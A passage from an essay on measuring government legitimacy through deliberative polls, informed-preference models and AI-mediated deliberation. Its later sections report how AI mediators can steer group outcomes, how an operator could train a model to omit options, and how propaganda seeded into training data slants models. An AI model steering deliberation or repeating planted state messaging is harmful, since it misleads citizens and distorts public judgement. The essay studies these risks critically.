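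In October 2020, however, a year after the weekend, 59.5 per cent of participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening". Ten months after the event, participants were following the campaign more closely than the control group, were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to, and knew more about which party controlled Congress.

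Some of the gap probably arose because the control group was slightly more conservative from the start and more of its members had no education beyond high school. The researchers used the control group to predict how each participant would vote, given party, education, opinion of both candidates and other characteristics. Participants with fairly moderate views still favoured Biden more than predicted, so these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

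Trump was president at the time, and the participants had met to discuss policy, not to judge him. If four days of such discussion can reduce an incumbent's vote a year later, a government has a strong interest in who organises these events and whether they happen at all.

### Sewage and a park in Zeguo

Zeguo is a township in Wenling, a city in eastern China. In 2005 it had about 120,000 permanent residents and as many migrants. Its officials had drawn up 30 infrastructure projects that would cost 137 million yuan in total, but expected to raise about 40 million. They agreed to use a deliberative poll to choose among the projects, and promised in advance to fund those that participants rated highest.

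*Deliberative Democracy in an Unlikely Place* (Fishkin, He and colleagues, 2010) reports that the organisers drew 275 people at random from the household registration list and offered each 50 yuan, about six dollars, to attend. Of these, 269 completed the first questionnaire, 257 attended and 235 completed the final questionnaire, a higher turnout than most polls get. The sample was flawed because households could choose which member took part, and about two-thirds of the participants were men. The registration list also presumably left out most of the migrants, who were half the people living there.

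The participants met for one day, 9 April 2005, in sixteen small groups moderated by local high-school teachers. Between group sessions, they questioned panels of experts. They rated each project from 0 to 10 before and after the meeting. For each project, the table gives the average ratings of participants who rated it both times.

| Project | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sewage treatment, Danyan | 7.5 | 9.1 |
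| Sewage treatment, Muyu | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Sewage treatment, whole town (early stage) | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Wenchang Main Avenue, a road through many villages | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Wenchang Park, first stage | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Wenchang Park, second stage | 5.2 | 3.5 |

Participants turned against Wenchang Park, a sort of town square that its backers had promoted as good for the town's image, and against roads that would serve only a few villages. In general, the more of the township a project would benefit, the more its rating rose (a correlation of 0.66 across the 30 projects). Participants' share of correct answers to four factual questions about Zeguo also rose, from 31 to 42 per cent, and the people who knew most at the end accounted for much of the change in opinion.

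There was little sign of the problems that critics of deliberation expect. Groups moved towards the extremes about as often as would be expected by chance. On most topics the participants as a whole moved away from the initial views of the entrepreneurs and merchants, so the richer participants don't seem to have dominated. The study had no control group, but it is hard to think of anything besides the deliberation that would have raised support for sewage projects so much in those few weeks.

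The local People's Congress approved the results, and the town built all twelve of the top-rated projects and none of the others. The ratings surprised Jiang Zhaohua, the township's Communist Party secretary, who had expected lower ones for sewage treatment and higher ones for roads and projects to improve the town's image. Zeguo held another deliberative poll the next year, and in 2008 it held one on the whole town budget. Of the 97 deputies to the local congress, 75 came to watch the 2008 poll before adjusting the budget.

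### Who wrote the list

The state was involved in almost every part of the Zeguo poll. Local officials designed all 30 projects. The working committee consisted of the deputy head of Wenling's propaganda department, another official, the township's party secretary and his deputy. The committee organised the experts who studied the projects, wrote the feasibility reports and drafted the briefing, though Fishkin's team helped with the briefing and the questionnaires. The moderators were teachers from the town's schools.

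None of this seems to have given officials the result they expected, since they lost several projects they liked. But their power to write the list mattered more than their power to influence the ranking, because the town would build something they had already proposed whatever participants decided. Participants could rank a sewage plant above a park, but they couldn't ask for a clinic, a tax cut or a new party secretary. Even an honest poll can therefore have no effect on a government's most important decisions, and a reader who sees only the ratings can't tell what was missing from the list.

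Suppose a city holds a deliberative poll on its failing waterworks. If the question is how best to protect the pipes from saboteurs, residents can discuss fences and cameras thoroughly without asking whether the saboteurs exist. The briefing can have the same effect. It may give three arguments for and three against each option, all of which assume that the ministry's account of the failures is true. An advisory committee will notice this only if some of its members doubt the account, so it matters who appoints them.

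Balancing the expert panel is hard because experts who disagree with the government need somewhere else to work. If the ministry employs every water engineer in the country, the panelists may disagree on technical matters such as pumps but all give the same answer about sabotage. Moderators can influence participants less visibly, by choosing which remarks to follow up or which questions to send to the panel. In Dallas, more than 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, which is good evidence that no moderator did so in an obvious way.

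A government can also misrepresent the results after the poll is over. It can publish only the findings it likes, or treat support for one reservoir as support for its whole water policy. Zeguo's leaders prevented most of this by promising to build whichever projects ranked highest. The promise constrained them because they made it before anyone knew which projects would win.

### Authoritarian deliberation

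Baogang He, who co-wrote the Zeguo study, has also done much to explain why a one-party state would want such polls. *Authoritarian Deliberation in China* (He and Warren, 2017) separates democracy from deliberation, though the two usually go together. Democracy gives people power over decisions that affect them, through votes and rights, while deliberation influences decisions through persuasion, without threats or bribes. A ruler can listen to reasons, and even act on them, while keeping the power to decide. He and Warren call this combination authoritarian deliberation.

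The rulers choose the topic, the place and the limits of the discussion. In China it is usually local and concerns practical government, and officials try to stop it from spreading to subjects they haven't approved. He and Warren suggest five reasons why a regime might find it useful:

- It gives discontented people somewhere to speak that the party controls.
- It tells officials what citizens want, which fear would otherwise hide from them.
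- It provides a forum for businesses, whose taxes local governments need.
- It protects officials from the suspicion that developers have bribed them.
- It spreads the blame for painful decisions.

Jiang Zhaohua said, "Although I gave up some final decision-making power, we gain more power back." He explained that the process had made the choice of projects more legitimate and easier to carry out. In a nearby town that gave land to chemical plants without consulting anyone, villagers rioted and blocked the roads.

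The deliberative poll in Zeguo was thus both a measure of opinion and a way of improving opinion of the government. That isn't necessarily sinister, since residents who think better of a government for building the sewage works they asked for have learned something true about it. But they may also infer that it would listen on other subjects, and the poll gave them no evidence of that. In *Authoritarian deliberation revisited*, He and Wagenaar (2018) write that "soft coercion" accompanies much of this deliberation, but also find that local participants manage to make some room for democratic expression.

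Defenders can reply that real influence over sewage is better than none, and that it may grow. He and Warren describe how it could grow. People who have had a say come to expect one, and officials find it awkward to stop asking. When deliberation ends in disagreement, leaders can't credibly claim that everyone agreed with them, so they increasingly hold a vote. The topics have also become more serious. In 2005 Beijing officials dismissed a proposal to let citizens' juries consider petitions, calling it too idealistic, but several local governments have since used such juries, and people now argue about land seizures and compensation at public forums. In Yanjin County, randomly selected citizens can add their own proposals to the budget, which partly answers the complaint about who writes the list.

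Little evidence supports the optimistic account so far. He and Warren know of no regime that has become democratic by gradually expanding deliberation, and they expect the authoritarian version to prevail in the short term. The number of official Chinese documents on public hearings rose from 193 in 2001 to 1,833 in 2010 and has stayed fairly high while Xi Jinping has tightened political control. Fishkin and colleagues concede that deliberative polls could slow democratisation by making undemocratic institutions more legitimate.

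For measuring legitimacy, the polls' topics matter more than the dispute about China's future. Discussion of constitutional or liberal democracy is forbidden under Xi, and He and Warren describe no deliberations about whether the party should rule. The polls may be an excellent guide to which sewage plant Zeguo needed, but they provide almost no evidence of whether its residents, after hearing both sides, would accept the political system that built it.

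### Can a weekend undo forty years?

Even if an independent body ran the whole poll, participants would arrive with their existing beliefs. The American results are the best evidence that a few days of deliberation can shift beliefs formed over years of one-sided media. Many of the partisans in Dallas had probably never heard the other side's case face to face, and the changes were largest on some of the most bitterly contested subjects.

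Fishkin and colleagues point out that a consultation aims to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh, so it succeeds even if their opinions revert once they return to their usual friends and news. This is a fair defence of the poll as a measure. But a government that controls the usual news can be confident that the informed opinion will fade, and if it fears only the next election or protest, it can wait out a bad result.

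A harder question is whether the weekend would work in a country with only one side. American partisans had heard different stories, so a random group of thirteen was almost certain to contain someone who could contradict the others. Suppose 20 per cent of residents doubt the story about the saboteurs. The chance that a group of thirteen contains at least one doubter is

$$1 - 0.8^{13} \approx 0.95.$$

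If forty years of broadcasts have reduced the doubters to 2 per cent, the chance is

$$1 - 0.98^{13} \approx 0.23.$$

More than three-quarters of the groups would then have nobody to raise the doubt, and a lone doubter in one of the remaining groups might keep quiet. The better the belief-shaping has worked, the more the poll depends on its briefing and experts to present the missing side, and on participants to trust strangers over what they learned at school.

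The Zeguo poll can't show whether deliberation changes beliefs that a state has instilled, because its residents had not been taught for decades to value Wenchang Park. Chen and Yang's Beijing students are a closer case. Their trust in the central government fell, but only after months of encouragement to read uncensored news. That suggests new information can change a belief in the government, though perhaps not over a single weekend. Talking with other people who are learning the same things might speed up the change, since information alone had so little effect in deliberative polls. Nobody seems to have tested this on a belief that a state had spent a generation instilling.

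Organisers could at least put the origin of the belief on the agenda. Participants might hear historians disagree about when the saboteur story first appeared and who told it, although a government would want to cancel this session more than any other. The session would be close to Williams's test, which asks what people would still believe once they understood how they came to believe it.

### Handing the discussion to an AI

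A deliberative poll needs trained moderators, a venue, travel and several days of people's time, which limits even well-funded polls to a few hundred participants. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue that language models could remove much of the cost. A model can prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep a discussion civil, and each extra participant requires only some more computing. They want AI to support human discussion but be kept out of formal decisions.

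*Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026) describes a platform that already uses AI to transcribe discussions, estimate how toxic or relevant a remark is, and keep track of the arguments. AI has also helped to choose which of the groups' questions go to the expert panel, and could draft agendas for human experts to check. These are sensible ways to save work, but they involve several of the steps at which an official in Zeguo could have influenced the result.

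The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. One language model writes a number of candidate statements, 32 for example, that try to express the group's common ground.
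3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by a standard voting rule and shows the group the winner.
5. Members criticise the statement, and the system writes and ranks new versions that take the criticism into account.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system also works in seconds. The experiments used groups of up to five, but Tessler and colleagues suggest that a thousand people could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would then combine the tables' statements ten at a time until one remained, and members could check the result at each level.

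A statement of common ground differs from a deliberative poll, which avoids asking for agreement so that nobody feels pressured to agree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the free communication that deliberation requires. A government would often welcome a statement that everyone can accept and that names nobody as responsible.

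Whoever controls the mediator could go further. Suppose five residents discuss the water supply and the system writes two candidates, a request that the ministry publish its repair records and a request for more guards against saboteurs. Three residents would prefer the first and two the second, so an accurate system selects the first. If it mispredicts one of those three votes, it selects the second. This can happen even when the voting rule is public and fair, because the error is in the predicted votes. An operator could also train the model that writes the candidates never to mention repair records. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the system's predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes, which would help with mispredicted votes but not with omitted requests. They leave open who should train and run such a system.

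A mediator may steer a group even if nobody wants it to. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 between charities, with five minutes for each discussion. In the larger of two studies, each group had one discussion with an AI that summarised, one with an AI that asked questions and pointed out weak reasoning, and one with no AI. The AI didn't significantly increase agreement, but it changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women got 3.8 percentage points less with the summarising AI and 5.5 points less with the questioning one.

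The transcripts suggest a mundane reason. The AI kept repeating and tidying up people's proposals, including unusual ones, which made odd suggestions look like serious options. The exact sizes of these shifts shouldn't be given much weight, because the researchers found them in exploratory analyses and the participants were strangers who talked for five minutes, rather than for a weekend as in Dallas. Still, a 5.5-point shift in Zeguo's budget would have moved 2.2 million yuan.

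Participants liked the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although it didn't make their shares of the conversation more equal. Parisi and colleagues warn that people may trust a process more under the same conditions in which it steers them. This weakens one of the usual checks on a deliberative poll, which is to ask participants whether the moderator influenced them. If a governing system ran its own moderator, participants could rate the process as very fair while the results shifted in the system's favour.

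A government could shape opinions more through a mediator that also answers factual questions, since conversations full of facts moved opinions most in the persuasion experiments. The legal paper *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls a similar danger "propaganda risk". The danger is that government agencies would control the AI systems that explain their own proposals to the public. Publishing how the system works is only a partial remedy because, as Enríquez and colleagues observe, a manipulative system could be completely open about its mechanisms and still undermine the discussion.

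In some designs, AI agents deliberate in place of the participants. On Habermolt, a public website, an AI agent interviews its user, then joins discussions and ranks statements on the user's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found in *HABERMOLT* that opinions the agents wrote on their own were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing users about the topic (an average similarity of 0.75 against 0.65, where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, but it suggests that the model's own view was partly replacing the users'. If a government supplied the model, some of the measured public opinion would be the government's own.

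AI could also help a government cheat before the poll begins. Low and colleagues describe research that uses language models to simulate how a population would respond to a policy. With a good enough simulation, officials could test ten briefings, each balanced enough to satisfy a fair-minded committee, and submit the one that suits them best. Suppose the government's approval after deliberation is normally distributed across such briefings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten would then beat the average briefing by about 4.6 points on average. Zeguo's officials couldn't have done this, because they didn't know what participants would say. A simple defence is to have the committee approve several versions and choose one by lottery.

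Control of the mediator might also affect who attends. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI ran it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If people who distrust the government also distrust its AI and stay at home, the poll will over-represent people who trust the government, even if invitations were random.

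An independent organiser could test for steering by randomly assigning some groups to deliberate without the AI and comparing their opinions with those of the other groups. But a deliberative poll of 500 people has only about 40 groups. Parisi's team had 225 in the study that found the 5.5-point shift, and each group held discussions both with and without an AI. A single poll would probably miss an effect of that size, so the organiser would have to pool results from many polls and keep the mediator unchanged throughout.

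## Informed and idealised preferences as the standard

In a deliberative poll, researchers inform a few hundred people about an issue and record what they conclude. Researchers can get a similar answer more cheaply from ordinary surveys, which include some people who know a lot about politics and many who know little. They use the answers of the first group to predict what the second would think if they knew more, and these estimated opinions are called informed preferences. Philosophers have a more demanding standard, idealised preferences, which are what people would want after full information and faultless reflection, and which nobody has ever observed.

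### Predicting an informed opinion

The survey has to ask people what they think and who they are, and also set them a short quiz, with questions such as which party controls the legislature. The researcher then fits an equation to the answers:

$$y_i = a + bK_i + cX_i + dK_iX_i + \text{error}$$

Here $y_i$ is person *i*'s opinion (1 for approval, 0 for disapproval), $K_i$ is the quiz score from 0 to 1, and $X_i$ is a personal trait such as owning a home. The product $K_iX_i$, called an interaction, allows knowledge to move different kinds of people in different directions. To simulate an informed public, the researcher leaves everyone's traits alone and sets every quiz score to 1:

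$$\hat{y}_i = (a + b) + (c + d)X_i$$

Informed approval is the average of these predictions. Published studies work in much the same way, but they use a dozen or more traits and fit curves that keep each prediction between 0 and 1.

Suppose half of a city's residents are tenants and half are homeowners, and that everybody either fails the quiz completely or gets everything right.

| | Share who passed the quiz | Approval among those who failed | Approval among those who passed | Approval overall |
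|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenants | 20% | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 50% | 60% | 56% |

Raw approval is 55 per cent. The equation has *a* = 0.6, *b* = −0.3, *c* = −0.1 and *d* = 0.4, so it predicts 30 per cent approval among informed tenants and 60 per cent among informed homeowners. Each group is half of the city, so informed approval is 45 per cent. A pollster who measured approval only among people who passed the quiz would get 52.5 per cent, because three-quarters of them are homeowners.

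In *Uninformed votes*, Bartels (1996) applied the method to six American presidential elections. With full information, the average voter's chance of supporting a candidate would have differed by about ten percentage points. Many of these errors cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats almost two. Bartels writes in *How smart is the American voter?* that actual votes in these elections fell about halfway between informed choices and a coin flip.

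*Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) found similar distortions in opinions on policy, which arose partly because some groups know much less about politics than others. In a later book, Althaus put the average shift at 6.5 points for the public as a whole. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) notes that informed voters would have elected the same president in all six of Bartels's elections. Knowledge can make more difference when voters have more parties to choose from. Similar simulations suggest that informed voters would have changed the outcome in two of six Swedish elections and one of six Canadian ones.

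Bartels's figure for incumbents is the most useful for judging raw approval. If ignorance adds five points to an incumbent's vote, perhaps because people hesitate to back a challenger they have barely heard of, then raw approval overstates how much informed citizens would support their government, even where the press is free.

The method can confuse the effects of personality with the effects of knowledge. People who do well on political quizzes may be more curious or more confident than others with the same job and income, and those traits could explain their opinions. If so, teaching everyone else the answers wouldn't change their opinions much. Random assignment avoids this problem. *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (Gilens, 2001) used it to test the effect of single facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the budget went to foreign aid. These facts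 changed people's political judgements, and general knowledge scores didn't capture the effect well, since a resident who can name every minister may not know how often the water mains burst.

Ahlstrom-Vij would even decide elections by this method. Everyone would vote, answer the quiz and give their personal details, and the predicted informed vote would determine the result. In a British survey from 2017, 49.4 per cent of respondents had voted to remain in the European Union, and the model estimated an informed Remain vote of 54.5 per cent. The estimate was 55.7 per cent when the model left out party identity and union membership, and 51.9 per cent when it included a measure of authoritarian attitudes. All three models favour Remain, but their estimates differ by almost four points, which is as large as the winning margin in many elections. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests averaging the results of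 all reasonable models, but someone would have to decide which models are reasonable.

### When the best-informed people watch the most official news

In all these countries, people who follow politics closely hear several sides of most arguments. But under a government that controls the news, the people who know the most political facts may be those who have heard the most from the government. Suppose 30 per cent of residents pass a quiz about the waterworks because they watch the ministry's broadcasts every evening, and 80 per cent of them approve of the ministry. Of the residents who fail, 50 per cent approve, so raw approval is 59 per cent. Setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum raises approval to 80 per cent, but this corrects for residents' lack of exposure to propaganda rather than for their ignorance.

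The best-known evidence on this comes from Brazil. In *Sources of Popular Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (1989), Barbara Geddes and John Zaller analysed a survey from 1972 and 1973, when a repressive military government censored the press. They reasoned that an official message wins someone over only if she hears it and then accepts it. People who pay more attention to politics hear more messages but are also better at resisting them. In the simplest version, a person with political awareness *a* has a chance *a* of hearing the message and a chance 1 − *a* of accepting it if she does. Her chance of being won over is therefore *a*(1 − *a*), which is highest, at 25 per cent, when *a* = 0.5 and falls to 9 per cent when *a* is 0.1 or 0.9.

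Support for the Brazilian government roughly followed this pattern. It was strongest among people in the broad middle range of awareness, who heard plenty of official news but had little basis for questioning it. The least aware had missed much of the news, and the most aware tended to resist it. So the opinions of the best-informed Brazilians would have been a better guide than raw approval to what people thought when the government's messages failed to persuade them.

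The usual equation could easily have missed this, because it assumes that approval rises or falls steadily with knowledge. Suppose residents fall into three groups:

| Quiz score | Share of residents | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

Raw approval is 59 per cent, and it is lower among the best-informed residents. But the straight line that best fits these figures slopes upwards, because most residents are in the first two groups, and it predicts 75 per cent approval for a perfect score. The researcher would report that ignorance had lowered approval by 16 points, although approval among people with a perfect score is actually 9 points below that of the public. An equation that allows a bend would fix this, but its estimate would depend heavily on the top group, which has only 100 members in a survey of 1,000 people and a margin of error of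 about ten points either way.

Brazil's military had seized power only in 1964, so any adult could remember civilian politics, which also gave the best-informed citizens a basis for resisting the official account. After forty years of one-sided schooling, even the most attentive residents might have no other account to compare with the official one. Approval would then keep rising with knowledge, even among the best informed.

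A government can also use the correction to decide whom to persuade. In the first example, 10 of every 100 residents were informed tenants, and three of those ten approved of the government. If it wins over three more of them, raw approval rises by 3 points but informed approval rises by 15, because each informed tenant stands in for five tenants in the equation. A government scored on informed approval could save money by ignoring most of the public and concentrating on people likely to pass the quiz.

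Whoever writes the quiz can also influence the result. The ministry might ask in which year saboteurs first attacked the waterworks. A resident who has worked out that there were no saboteurs will get this wrong, and the model will classify her as someone who needs more information. In response to a milder version of this worry, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that people who know one area of politics tend to know the others, so the choice of questions makes little difference. The evidence for that pattern comes mainly from the United States, and it may not hold where the press reports some facts every day and is banned from printing others. Among Chinese students, a quiz on the leaders' names would probably identify different people as informed than a quiz on censored events would, and a cautious student might pretend not to know about the censored events.

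Even a correction of zero is hard to interpret. A small gap between actual and informed preferences could mean that people are well informed, or that they would hold the same opinions whatever they knew. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Do we live in a "post-truth" era?*, argues that if facts have come to matter less in politics, this gap should shrink. In American data from 2004 to 2016 it did shrink, on party preference and on issues such as immigration and gun laws. If a government had persuaded everyone equally, including the people who score highest on knowledge quizzes, there would be no gap and the government would pass the test.

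### What people would want if they knew everything

The obvious repair is to demand better information than any quiz can test. Richard Brandt developed one version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, threatens or rewards her. For example, a man may avoid a trade only because his parents looked down on it. His aversion is irrational if it would fade once he had thought often enough about what the work is like.

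This procedure would remove much of the belief-shaping. A resident who went through it would give up any desire that depended on believing in saboteurs. However, Brandt limits the relevant facts to those available at the time, roughly what current science accepts and what public evidence supports. A ministry can therefore change what counts as full information by withholding its repair records. A standard meant to be beyond the government's control has to include the facts the government has hidden.

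Peter Railton's version, in *Moral Realism* (1986), treats the informed self as an adviser. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his own condition, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. What is good for Lonnie is what the informed Lonnie would want him to want, which may differ from what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. This distinction is useful in politics, because a fully informed resident would not need a public inquiry into the waterworks but would presumably advise her ignorant self to demand one.

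Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar idea to the whole of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what goal to give an AI far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky's simplest example has a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred would give him box B. The AI would do the same for everyone, on every question, in roughly these steps:

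1. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the person they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up alongside everybody else.
2. It works out how uncertain these predictions are, and how far they have moved from what the person wants today.
3. It looks for wishes that most of these improved people share.
4. It acts only on those wishes, and a minority finds it easier to block an action than a majority does to start one.

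One purpose of the scheme was to prevent the programmers from imposing their own values. They would specify the procedure but have no more influence over its outcome than anyone else alive. A legitimacy measure needs similar protection from the government it measures. One could ask how many people would endorse their government after this kind of extrapolation, and the government couldn't raise that number by praising itself on television.

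### The order of the lessons

Using informed preferences as the standard assumes there is a fact about what a person would want with full information. Several philosophers have argued that often there is no such fact.

David Velleman objected in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can affect a person differently depending on how she represents it. A resident may learn from a figure in a report, or from a film of the funerals, that a flood killed 300 people. Brandt wants her to picture the facts vividly, but she could picture a flood vividly in many ways, and the facts don't determine which is correct.

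David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) points out that knowing what a life is like may require living it, and that living one life can spoil a person's appreciation of another. Someone raised in an Amish community, with little idea of what the outside world offers, has an experience that a well-travelled person can't have. An informed self comparing the two lives has to live them in some order, and the first will affect how she experiences the second. Making her forget each life before she starts the next doesn't obviously help, because she must eventually remember them all at once, and her reaction may depend on how the memories come back.

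Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), also asks why an ordinary person should defer to a fully informed version of herself merely because that version knows more. Someone who had absorbed every fact about every life open to her would be very different from the person she was before, and might be bored by everything she used to care about.

The order in which people learn facts is an especially serious problem for a measure of a government's legitimacy. Suppose a resident learns that the regime ended a famine before she learns about its prisons, and regards the prisons as necessary for stability. If she learns about the prisons first, she regards the famine relief as an attempt to win forgiveness. She ends up with the same true beliefs either way, but approves of the regime only in the first case. Even ten facts can be arranged in 3,628,800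 orders. Whoever chooses the order can then choose the verdict without lying or leaving anything out, which makes the standard riggable in Armstrong's sense.

The most practical reply is to count only the verdicts that don't depend on the order in which people learn the facts. If 40 per cent of residents would approve of the government whatever the order, 35 per cent would disapprove whatever the order, and the verdicts of the other 25 per cent would depend on it, then idealised approval is between 40 and 65 per cent. Yudkowsky's scheme includes a similar precaution, since the AI does nothing where its predictions vary widely. A range is better than a falsely precise figure, though it may be too wide to be useful, and a government would naturally quote its upper end.

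Railton's adviser partly answers Rosati. Nobody has to become her informed self or share its tastes, just as a patient doesn't have to share his doctor's. But a patient has reasons to think that his doctor wants him to recover. Rosati suggests in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996) that an idealisation has authority over someone only if she would care about its result when thinking under ordinary good conditions. That seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out an informed self whom nobody would want to consult. However, it makes the standard depend on what people now find convincing, which the government has had forty years to influence.

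### Full information about the facts, and values from school

By definition, a government cannot influence the factual beliefs behind an idealised preference, because no broadcast can change what people would believe if they saw through every broadcast. A fully informed resident knows who broke the pipes. The same is often said of the whole preference, but an idealisation has to begin with somebody's values, which the government may have shaped, and learning the facts may not change them.

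Suppose two residents learn everything there is to know about the waterworks, including that the saboteurs never existed and that the ministry neglected its pumps. One, who grew up believing that a city owes its people clean water, wants the minister to resign. The other, who learned at school that hardship is noble and complaint is shameful, thinks worse of the minister but still believes a good citizen should endure hardship quietly. Full information doesn't change that belief, because she isn't wrong about any fact.

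Idealisation can be written as a function *F* that takes a person's present values *v* to her idealised preferences *F*(*v*). A government can't change *F*, but its schools can change *v*, and this can change *F*(*v*) unless *F* gives the same result for every *v*. Idealised preferences are therefore beyond the government's influence only if everybody would converge on the same values after enough reflection. Some philosophers believe that they would, but nobody knows. Carroll and colleagues found that singling out one favoured set of preferences has problems even without this difficulty.

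Yudkowsky's extra conditions help a little. The second resident might wish she were braver, or might have learned to complain if she had grown up among people who did. But her idea of the person she wishes to be also comes partly from school. And an extrapolation that can change her values as well as her beliefs needs a rule for which changes count as growth. Yudkowsky's rule is to extrapolate people as they would wish, which makes the result depend on what they were taught to wish for.

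Hypothetical approval may not make a government legitimate at all. Keren, in *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent*, considers the proposal that policy on some scientific questions should follow what the public would decide if it were informed. Keren argues that such a hypothetical decision is at most evidence about which policy is best and has no authority of its own. In the same way, a gym can't charge a woman for membership just because she would have joined if she had understood the health benefits.

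Ahlstrom-Vij takes nearly the opposite view, that for political purposes people's informed preferences are their real ones. Keren's position is safer for a measure and gives up little. A researcher who treats simulated approval as evidence can weigh it against other evidence, including what people say they want. If simulated approval itself makes a government legitimate, what actual citizens say has no bearing on its legitimacy.

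### Who does the computing

Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that once rulers claim to know what people's "real" selves want, they can ignore or bully actual people in the name of those selves. Measuring legitimacy by informed preferences carries this danger. A government with 30 per cent raw approval could announce that 70 per cent of citizens would approve if they were informed, and treat the difference as proof that its citizens need more instruction.

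A government could inflate its simulated approval without falsifying anything, because somebody has to choose the quiz questions, the traits to hold constant, and the shape of the curve. Ten optional traits alone give 1,024 versions of the equation. An optimizer could try them all in a few seconds, and the government could publish the version with the highest approval, along with a respectable argument for each choice. In a one-party state, for instance, holding party membership constant would mean that the simulated citizens learn everything about politics but remain exactly as loyal to the party as before. The government could defend that choice as respecting people's political identity, which is Ahlstrom-Vij's reason for including party identity.

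If the government published its data, outsiders could rerun such a regression and see how much the result depends on the choices. They couldn't do the same with a full extrapolation of the kind Yudkowsky describes. The system running it is assumed to understand people better than they understand themselves, so nobody else could tell if it made a mistake. Yudkowsky discusses letting someone look at the predicted result and veto it before the AI acts. That could catch an obviously monstrous outcome, but it is much less likely to catch a forecast that people will, on reflection, be quite satisfied with the AI that produced it.

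### Informed citizens made of text

Researchers may be tempted to use language models instead of surveying people and running a regression. They can tell a model to answer as a 45-year-old tenant who has read all the evidence on the waterworks, and repeat this for every kind of resident. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes proposals to use models as "proxy citizens", which stand in for individuals or groups in civic processes and give policymakers a substitute for constant surveys.

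So far, LLM-simulated opinions aren't very good substitutes for real ones. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) finds the evidence inconclusive. Some studies reproduce the average opinion of large groups by giving the LLM a demographic backstory, while others report systematic failures, especially for minorities and people outside the West. Backstories also tend to flatten differences of opinion within a group. A measure with that fault would make a divided country look united, and many governments would prefer not to correct the error.

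Simulating *considered* opinion is harder still, because the model has to reproduce both people's initial opinions and how those opinions change. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with real Koreans. Agents with census-based identities often produced opinions that were too concentrated, and didn't reliably reproduce the differences between demographic groups. Even agents given the profiles of real survey respondents failed to match the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions changed between survey waves. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to identify arguments and perspectives, not to replace the public's own opinions.

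Better models may well fix some of these faults, but they would still learn from text what an informed citizen thinks, and governments write, commission and delete a great deal of text. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts showed the effect of deletion in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) by training simple language systems on two Chinese-language encyclopedias, the censored Baidu Baike and the uncensored Chinese Wikipedia. The systems trained on Baidu associated words such as "democracy" with more negative terms than those trained on Wikipedia did, because they had learned from text the censors let through.

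Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found large quantities of material from China's propaganda authorities in openly available Chinese training data (*Propaganda is already influencing large language models*, 2025). Commercial models had memorised distinctive propaganda phrases at higher rates than phrases from other documents. When the researchers gave an open model extra training on state propaganda, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably, so the text itself can cause a favourable slant. Commercial models were also more positive about those leaders and institutions when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English.

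Many of these models came from American companies that had no wish to please Beijing. A government can therefore influence a simulation of its citizens' informed opinions without owning the model or contacting its owner. The Chinese government also has more direct means at home, where rules in force since 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

It is less clear how easily a government can do this on purpose. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in a third of its tests. The network had published millions of articles that hardly anyone read, possibly to reach AI systems. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that chatbots repeated such claims in only about 5 per cent of answers, mostly on obscure topics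 where there was little else to find. That result is reassuring about famous controversies, but less so about a subject like a city's waterworks, where the ministry may have written nearly everything available.

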